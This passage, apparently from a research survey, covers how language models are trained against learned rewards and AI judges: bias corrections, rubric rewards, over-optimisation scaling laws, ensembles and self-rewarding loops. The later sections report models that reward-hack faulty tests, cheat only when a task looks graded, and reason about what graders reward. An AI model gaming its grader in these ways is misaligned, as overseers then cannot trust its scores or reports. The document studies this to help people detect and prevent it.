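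The correction works on the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers it computes just before it produces a score. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for padded solutions, subtracted the average for short ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from the activations $h$ of every new response:

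$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes the entire component along $p$. The method needs a few hundred examples and no retraining. It closed most of the length gap in three of the newer models, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant.

The correction also reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer to a multiple-choice question had lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. After the correction, the effect ranged from a 1.8-point drop to a 3.6-point gain. But some of the preference it removed was desirable. On mathematics questions that Skywork-Llama-8B had judged correctly, it originally scored a plain correct answer above a hedged one every time, but did so only 60% of the time after the correction.

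The results for position bias were mixed. When the answer options were in a list, the correction greatly reduced DeBERTa's bias towards the last option but left Skywork-Llama-8B's smaller bias unchanged.

Sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user, was hard to correct. The researchers selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The models scored agreement highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B lowered this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one benchmark. But when the user was right and the model had been wrong, the same change reduced how often the model sided with the user from 57.0% to 16.8%. The correction suppressed agreement in general, because the activations did not cleanly separate deference from agreement with a correct statement.

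The last bias concerns writing style. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely a response was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and some reached 0.2 to 0.4. They interpret this as evidence that reward models favour or penalise particular models' styles. But these are only correlations, and some models may simply write better responses.

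The corrections for length, position and uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers' test for harm allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. When reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the length correction almost eliminated the link between length and reward but raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The researchers did not train policies on the corrected rewards, and removing one bias can push a policy towards another, as Lamparth and colleagues found.

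### Generative reward models

Developers are also replacing the single score with written reasoning. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a critique of the responses before giving a verdict or a score. Unlike an off-the-shelf AI judge, it is usually trained for the task. It can work through a calculation before deciding, and engineers can tell it in words what to ignore. For example, the prompt in *Generative Reward Models* (2024) includes instructions to disregard the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants.

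A reward model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily explain its verdict. As *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out, the usual training method checks only the final choice. With two options, even a worthless critique leads to the right choice half the time, and training then reinforces the critique along with the choice. A critique that praises a response's rigour may therefore come from a model that has learned to reward length. An engineer would get stronger evidence of what the model rewards by changing the response's length and repeating the comparison than by reading the critique.

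*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how AI can supply the training labels at this stage too. Several frontier models score each response against a list of criteria, and the developers keep the median score for each criterion. They use reinforcement learning to train a smaller generative reward model to match these medians. Taking the median limits the effect of one model's unusual scores but doesn't remove errors that most of the models share.

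### Rubrics written by models

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response. For a medical question, the criteria might include asking about current medication and advising urgent care for certain symptoms. A judge marks each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. Rubrics partly address the identifiability problem because they name the features that should count, so a reviewer can see whether length is among them. But a policy can satisfy every item while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

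Experts would need a long time to write a rubric for each of thousands of prompts, so models now write them. In *MatrixReward* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five criteria for each of 2,560 prompts after seeing four sample responses. The same Qwen model scored the policy's responses during training and judged the finished policy on all four benchmarks. Any fault this model overlooks could therefore raise both the reward and the benchmark results.

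*Rubricon* (2026) has a better test. It trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on rubrics from two automatic generators, then graded the results against expert-written rubrics for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The model trained on Rubricon's rubrics scored higher at every checkpoint. The experts' criteria come from outside the loop, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite decided whether responses met the criteria in both training and evaluation. The comparison also included no model trained on expert-written rubrics, so it shows that one generator is better than the other, but not how either compares with experts.

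*Writer-R1* (2026) compares model-written rubrics with human-curated ones for writing tasks. A large model produced 19,000 rubrics, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write similar ones. They had three versions of DeepSeek-V3 revise their responses with each kind of rubric. The small model's rubrics matched the human-curated ones for one version, with a score of 0.803, and led by 0.022 and 0.026 for the other two. But the test used the rubrics to guide revisions, not as a training reward, so it didn't check whether a policy trained on them would exploit their flaws.

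Another approach is to learn the rubrics from human choices. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a rubric generator earns reward when its criteria score the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The rest of the reward comes from a format check and an AI judge's assessment of the rubric. This ties the criteria to human preferences, but it brings back the ambiguity about why people preferred a report. If people always preferred the longer report, a criterion such as "covers many subtopics" would rank every pair correctly, whether or not readers cared about coverage.

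### What open-weight developers report

Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often publish reports on how they trained the models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that the documentation is often incomplete.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using fixed rules wherever an answer could be verified, such as the result of a mathematics problem, and a trained reward model elsewhere. To reduce reward hacking, the preference data for that model included the reasoning behind each reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company has since dropped conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks without a simple check, it now uses rubric-guided data and has the policy itself act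 as a generative reward model. Reinforcement learning improves the model's judging and answering together. DeepSeek says that this makes scoring "highly robust" and needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". These are the developer's own assessments, and the judge shares all its parameters with the policy it scores.

Z.ai trained GLM-5 with a more mixed system, combining three sources of reward for general conversation so that each can compensate for the others' weaknesses (*GLM-5*, 2026). Rules are precise but cover few qualities. Reward models that output a number give steady signals but are easier to hack, while generative reward models are harder to hack but give noisier scores.

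People still intervene at several points in GLM-5's training. Experts write responses that serve as models of style, and human reviewers help filter the role-playing data by criteria the developers defined. Outside annotation companies help write mathematics and science problems. For tasks in which the model operates a computer terminal, an AI agent refines automatically generated exercises using a human-written rubric that includes a check for shortcuts the model might exploit. When choosing a judge to evaluate web search, the developers found that open-source judges could introduce systematic bias, and they picked the one that best matched human-annotated answers.

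### Deciding which features should not count

The corrections in *One Bias After Another* depend on decisions that preference data do not contain. Fein and colleagues decided that a wordy correct solution should beat a short wrong one. They also decided that a plain correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. They needed these decisions to build the contrasting examples and measure the errors. The developers of a medical assistant might instead rank the hedged correct answer first when a doctor ought to confirm it.

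Engineers would still have to decide what to reward even if they collected more preferences. If people tend to choose the longer of two responses, engineers cannot tell from more labels by the same people whether they value thoroughness or are misled by length. Engineers can test this by padding responses without adding content, but they still have to decide how much thoroughness is worth when it makes an answer slower to read.

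Even after choosing a feature to correct for, engineers have to decide how strong the correction should be. Fein and colleagues tried to make reward models favour confident statements only when the answer was right. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, Skywork-Llama-8B did slightly better than it had without the correction. They could choose the right setting because the questions had known answers, whereas for an essay or a piece of advice, someone has to supply a standard.

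A capable AI agent could do much of this work. Researchers have documented length bias and sycophancy thoroughly, so the agent could list such biases, write the contrasting examples and fit the corrections. It would have more trouble with a fault that nobody has identified yet. GLM-5's developers brought in expert-written responses because they saw that training on model-written text alone led to verbose, formulaic prose. An AI judge that wrote the same way might well have rated that prose highly.

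## How policy optimisation exploits errors in the reward

The example of a reward model with a low average error showed that policy optimisation can make a rare, unnoticed fault common. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so overrated responses are more common among the top scorers than among responses in general.

### Why high scores contain more errors

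Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent random error, and that the true reward and the error each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a developer samples 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, its proxy reward will be about 4.6 points above average. About 2.3 of those points will come from true quality and 2.3 from error, even though the errors across all 1,000 responses average about zero.

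Selection of this kind is wasteful, but it doesn't make the policy worse, because half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward. True reward falls only if the errors favour bad responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model writes response A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy gives 60% of its weight to the true reward and 40% to an irrelevant feature that C has in abundance. The resulting scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so C scores highest despite having the lowest true reward. A test on the model's ordinary responses would probably miss this error, because A and B make up 98% of the sample and the proxy ranks them correctly.

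Applying the formula for the optimal policy to these numbers shows what happens as developers weaken the KL penalty.

| Price of the KL penalty, $\beta$ | Share of response C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.02 | 10.0% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.005 | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

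At first the policy replaces B with A, which raises both rewards. Once it has almost stopped writing B, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing A with C.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this selection in real training runs. The researchers trained models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images, and checked the answers with an oracle, a more reliable test not used in training. Under several reward designs, the oracle rejected a larger share of the answers that had gained proxy reward than of the answers overall. In one run on questions about charts, where the reward covered only the format of the answer, the reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

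### The over-optimisation curve

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen human preference fall while the predicted reward still looked good, but tracing the whole curve of that decline with human labels would have cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

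They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold reward closely followed two curves:

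$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ governs the initial rise and $\beta$ the later decline. (This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 5$, where the gold reward is 2.5, and returns to zero at $d = 10$. Gao and colleagues went as far as best-of-60,000, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 3.2. Reaching $d = 5$ would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

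Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy. Its curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it peaks at $d \approx 4.5$ and returns to zero at $d \approx 12.2$.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy drifting away from the reward model's training data, which they call extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

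The proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward peaks, eventually in rough proportion to $d$, so a developer who sees only the proxy cannot tell when to stop optimising. In the best-of-$n$ example, the proxy reward would about double between $d = 5$ and $d = 10$, while the gold reward fell from 2.5 to 0.

Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change smoothly with the size of the reward model, a human or AI engineer could fit the curve on small runs and forecast the peak of a larger one. Fitting the curve requires gold scores from the small runs, so forecasting can reduce the number of outside measurements but not eliminate them. If human labellers prefer answers that merely look right, a gold model trained on their labels will too, and the curve will show an improvement when the policy produces more of these answers.

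Fresh labels can postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into $k$ rounds, each with a reward model trained on new labels, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. In the reinforcement-learning example, a single run to $d = 12.2$ gains nothing, while four rounds covering the same distance gain about 6.8 points. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round sum to the total. The new labels must also come from the source that defines the true reward.

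### Later measurements

Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

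AI judges with rubrics produce the same pattern. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to 1,000 difficult medical prompts, using rubrics written by physicians. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the training judge's score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

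A fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down without making the two curves diverge, so it could not explain these results. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's scores are not ground truth and that its errors might change as the policy changes. They used it only for periodic tests because it cost 20 times as much as the other judge.

They also tried a simple automatic remedy, leaving out a random 30–50% of the rubric's criteria at each step so that the policy could not rely on satisfying any one of them. The science runs then finished at about 53% instead of 46%, but they had still fallen 16 to 18 points from their peaks. The gain on the medical questions was 1 to 2 points. The remedy slowed the decline, but developers would still have needed the second judge to find the best checkpoint.

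True reward doesn't always improve before it declines. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose. Those figures come from only 84 questions, but the final model scored 43 points lower than the original on a larger set of 320. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The logged KL divergence had reached only 0.007 by step 45. Training logs usually average the divergence over tokens, so this number is probably not comparable with Gao and colleagues' figures for whole responses.

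*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that other reward errors, such as a constant added to every score, cause no decline. It cites work by Khalaf and colleagues that identifies four ways the true reward can change as optimisation increases: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. An automated engineer therefore can't use the same stopping point for every run.

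It might use the amount of preference data as a guide. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a ceiling on the gain in true reward. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Spending more KL helps only until $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$. Beyond that, the data cannot identify better responses, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors.

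The best achievable gain rises very slowly with more data. If it is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this relationship over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gold reward, and it held even when they made about a third of the labels disagree with the gold model's ranking.

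However, the formula is only an approximate stopping rule. Nobody can directly measure $p$, the theory's stand-in for how well labels carry over between prompts. The experiments also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and located each peak with the gold model.

### Ensembles of reward models

A common automatic remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores. As with panels of AI judges, this helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If each of $k$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

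$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models cut the variance by 40%, and no number of models can cut it by more than half.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished responses. Ensembles generalised better than single reward models, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. But some forms of reward hacking survived even in the separately pretrained ensembles, because every member made similar errors.

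Developers can also use disagreement between ensemble members as a warning, because it reveals errors that only some of them make. But if all the members overrate the same response, the average is high and the disagreement low, which looks like a confident and correct verdict. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a version of this. Errors specific to one judge cause disagreement and cancel in the average, but an error that all the judges share does neither, and the policy can still exploit it.

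A small amount of outside information can protect accuracy better than extra judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Its accuracy eventually collapsed while its reward kept rising, whether it judged its own answers or shared the judging with three other models. When they gave the single judge the correct answers to 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly. This result comes from one small model and problems with known answers, so it may not carry over to advice or essays.

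### The limits of the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but did not raise it at any given distance from the starting policy. They compare the effect to early stopping, and warn that the result may depend on other settings of the run. If the comparison holds, choosing the strength of the penalty is like choosing when to stop, and the proxy reward is no better a guide to the right strength than to the right stopping point.

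Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that even a very strict KL penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy can then behave exactly like the reference model 99.9% of the time and write responses with errors above 1,000 the rest of the time. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about 1 point at a KL divergence of only 0.013. If the policy instead writes a response with an error above a million once in every million responses, the gain is the same and the divergence is about 0.00003. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the policy stays almost identical to the reference model and is, on average, no better.

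If the errors are light-tailed, this strategy requires too much KL divergence. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the same 1-point gain at $t = 1{,}000$ would require a KL divergence of about 1. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the true reward rise without limit.

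Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models were mostly reassuring. The scores that Starling 7B gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama model were roughly normal, although its scores for random text were harder to interpret. An automated search for high-scoring text found only modest rewards, and the Llama model would almost never write the sequences that earned them. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by roughly 0.02 points. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and both reward models are now old. Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, though the cap distorts training if very large true rewards are possible.

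But Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation in ordinary reward models, so light tails are evidently not enough to prevent it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the assumption of independence fails. In their example, the reward is correct on average at every level of quality but has random errors on mediocre responses only. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors, and strong optimisation leaves the policy no better than at the start. To rule this out, someone has to compare the reward's errors with the true quality of the responses, which requires a way to measure that quality.

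### How far learned cheating spreads

So far, the harm from an undetected exploit has been worse responses to the prompts it affects. The harm could be greater if learning to cheat on some tasks changes how a model behaves on others. This concern is greatest with faulty training tasks, such as coding problems whose automatic tests are wrong. An honest solution fails these tests, so only a shortcut earns reward, and training makes shortcuts more common.

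In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned this kind of cheating on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training went on to misbehave on unrelated tasks. That summary comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, who have since run their own study outside production training and released the code. Wang and colleagues' survey offers an explanation for such results: a model that repeatedly exploits its evaluator may learn to treat satisfying the evaluator as a separate goal from doing the task, and this strategy carries over to new settings.

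Qi and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reached a narrower conclusion in August 2026. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, they deliberately trained a version of Claude on faulty environments, and it cheated on graded tasks. On other requests it behaved as well as the ordinary model, unless the prompt presented them as graded.

The two findings may conflict less than they seem. Experiments on unrelated tasks are still tests, so a model that cheats whenever it recognises a test could look broadly misaligned in experiments and behave well with ordinary users. The models' earlier training may also have affected how far the cheating spread. Giving both models the same tests, with and without signs of grading, would help separate these explanations.

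Either result would cause trouble for a fully automated pipeline. If cheating spreads widely, one faulty set of tasks can damage behaviour that the reward never covered. If it stays within graded tasks, ordinary users may be safer, but an automated engineer gets nearly all its evidence from those tasks, so the model would be least trustworthy on the tests used to decide whether to keep training it.

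OpenAI's alignment blog uses the term reward-seeking for a model that adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test or a monitor after release. The blog reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. The smooth decline they measured may therefore be a poor guide to a capable model that works out how its reward works.

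One proposal for limiting the damage is to teach a model that exploiting a test is compatible with good behaviour in general, so that it doesn't see itself as a cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting this view, then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about shortcuts. It also trained comparison models on a version with the loopholes closed, to separate the effects of cheating from those of reinforcement learning in general. The paper concluded that the documents did not protect the model against wider misalignment.

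There is better evidence for repairing the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3, on tasks with realistic opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a required check or interfering with the code that scores the result. The models cheated in 0% to 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, while the related DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6%. The researchers associate the difference with reinforcement learning, but V3 had some of that too, so the type or amount of training may matter more than its presence. Simple changes to the tasks cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88%, without reducing honest success. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where honest solutions were more difficult to find.

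## Training a model on its own judgements

In a closed loop, the policy and the AI judge are the same model. The model answers a prompt several times, scores its own answers, pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and trains on the pair. The updated model repeats the process on new prompts. The labels get better each round if the model's judging improves along with its answering; otherwise, each round trains the model on errors it cannot detect.

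Yang and colleagues call a loop self-improving if it runs without people once started, even if it uses outside components such as a verifier. A fully automated loop can therefore include an independent check. Self-rewarding training, the best-known version, has no such check on its reward.

### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method using Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model assess answers that people had already ranked, and kept the assessments whose scores matched the human ranking.

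In each round of the loop that followed, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each. It then scored its own answers out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because repeated scores for the same answer varied, the researchers averaged three per answer. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

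| | Before the loop | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Average length of answers, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The model became a slightly better judge even though the loop gave it no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a kind of instruction-following, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. But two rounds raised agreement by 3 points on a test set of 541 examples, and part of that gain could be chance. Training on examples built from human rankings had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

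The longer answers make the win rates hard to interpret, because GPT-4 may have rewarded length. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models, though people can favour long answers too. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They left open whether it leads to reward hacking.

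They also used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when each stage of training should stop, so their loop had more outside help than its name suggests.

### A guarantee of confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, provide a mathematical argument for the loop. They replace the written score with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the current model $\pi_t$ gives to a response. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy, with the current model as the reference, gives

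$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round therefore raises the model's probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them, which favours whatever was already most likely. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After one round they are 66%, 24% and 11%, and after three rounds the first answer has 98.3%. The model is now almost always right if that answer is correct, but if the second answer is correct, its probability has fallen from 30% to 1.7%.

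Real training learns from a limited sample, and the paper's main theorem allows for this. With $n$ pairs per round and $T$ rounds, consider the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own likeliest response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this share is at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

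Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log probability between that response and the second most likely one. The initial model's uncertainty is measured by $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely response. With 10,000 pairs per round and $c = 0.25$, each extra round divides the term containing $\kappa_0$ by about 7, so the initial model's uncertainty soon has little effect. The other term falls only with more pairs.

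The theorem assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ stay above zero throughout, and that the class of models under training contains the ideal policy. The first assumption is demanding for long text, so the bound is much more useful for short answers than for essays. If the most likely response has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. The bound is then uninformative with fewer than about a billion pairs per round, unless $\gamma$ is well above 1.

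A more basic limitation is that neither correctness nor human preference appears in the bound. The theorem guarantees that the model will become confident in its own most likely answer, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. The loop improves accuracy if that answer is usually right. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the method of Yuan and colleagues, whose judge assesses each answer against written criteria and can prefer an unlikely one.

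### Whether traits grow over rounds

Repeated training on a model's own output might also strengthen its bad habits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). They gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, then trained each generation on text from the one before. GPT-4o mini scored the trait's strength out of 100, and the researchers counted the trait as amplified if its score rose at least 15 points above its initial level in the fourth cycle or later.

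When each generation only imitated the previous one's text, traits mostly persisted or faded. This is why the process is called "idempotent", a mathematical term for an operation that has no further effect when repeated. Only 12 of 270 runs on free-form documents amplified a trait. In the chat experiments, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers started from 24 examples but almost vanished when they started from 26. They also repeated one run in which it had grown, using ten different random seeds, and it did not grow in any of the repeats.

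Preference training was the exception. Roe and colleagues used DPO with the latest model's answers as the chosen responses and the original model's as the rejected ones. In each cycle, they continued training from the latest checkpoint. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings. The models still wrote mostly coherent text, but their sentences became much shorter. When the researchers restarted each cycle from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

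Self-rewarding training, like the experiments of Roe and colleagues, uses DPO and continues from the latest checkpoint. In those experiments, the latest model's answer won every time by design, but in a self-rewarding loop both answers come from the same model, so a trait grows only if the judge tends to score it higher. This may be why answer length doubled in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Restarting from the original model would slow such growth, but the judge's bias would still enter each new set of labels.

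### Zhou's hidden-anchor audit

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested whether a model's judgements of its own answers remain reliable once it trains on them. The main experiment used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and GSM8K, a set of maths problems that each have a single number as the answer. In each round, the model answered 128 training questions four times each and judged every answer without seeing the correct one. It then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

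Zhou checked the results on 1,319 separate test questions by comparing the model's final answers with the known ones. This check, which Zhou calls a hidden anchor, was hidden from the model and never affected the reward. Zhou also suppressed the model's reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and making it reply in a fixed format. This reduced its accuracy to about 21% and gave the judge many wrong answers to assess.

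Training raised the share of answers the judge approved from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five rounds, approval stayed near 90% and accuracy remained roughly flat.

A short derivation shows where the gap comes from. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and FNR its false-negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects). The judge's approval rate is

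$$p = a(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}$$

and subtracting the accuracy gives

$$\text{gap} = p - a = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$$

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones:

$$0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036 = 0.507$$

After training, it accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of correct ones:

$$0.798 \times 0.906 - 0.202 \times 0.035 = 0.716$$

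Zhou's average gap after training is slightly larger, at 0.735, because these error rates come from the run in which the judge's scores inflated least.

More than two-thirds of the final gap therefore existed before training began, so the headline figure combines the judge's initial weakness with the effect of training on its verdicts. The rise in the false-positive rate from 65% to 91% shows the effect of training alone. The number of wrong answers barely changed, but the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept. These were tidy and, on average, shorter than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before, so a preference for length cannot explain the result.

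As a control, Zhou trained the same model with the same method but rewarded answers that exactly matched the correct ones. The gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 3 points. In the corresponding run with the judge's reward, approval rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat, so the judge's reward caused the inflation, not DPO itself. The control matters because training can fail for other reasons. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lin in which a coding model's success rate rose and then collapsed even though genuine tests supplied the reward.

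The control also shows that the policy had little room to improve in this setting, since even a perfect reward added only 3 points. By contrast, when Rentschler and Roberts let their model write out its reasoning, training on its own verdicts raised its accuracy on the same kind of problems from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching a run that used the correct answers. The collapse came only with much longer training, as the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Self-judgement may work well while a model has easy improvements to make, and become dangerous when persuading the judge is easier than solving more problems.

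### Panels of judges

An obvious remedy is to add judges from other companies. Zhou had several models reassess the same answers, without training any of the models. Zhou also tried a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
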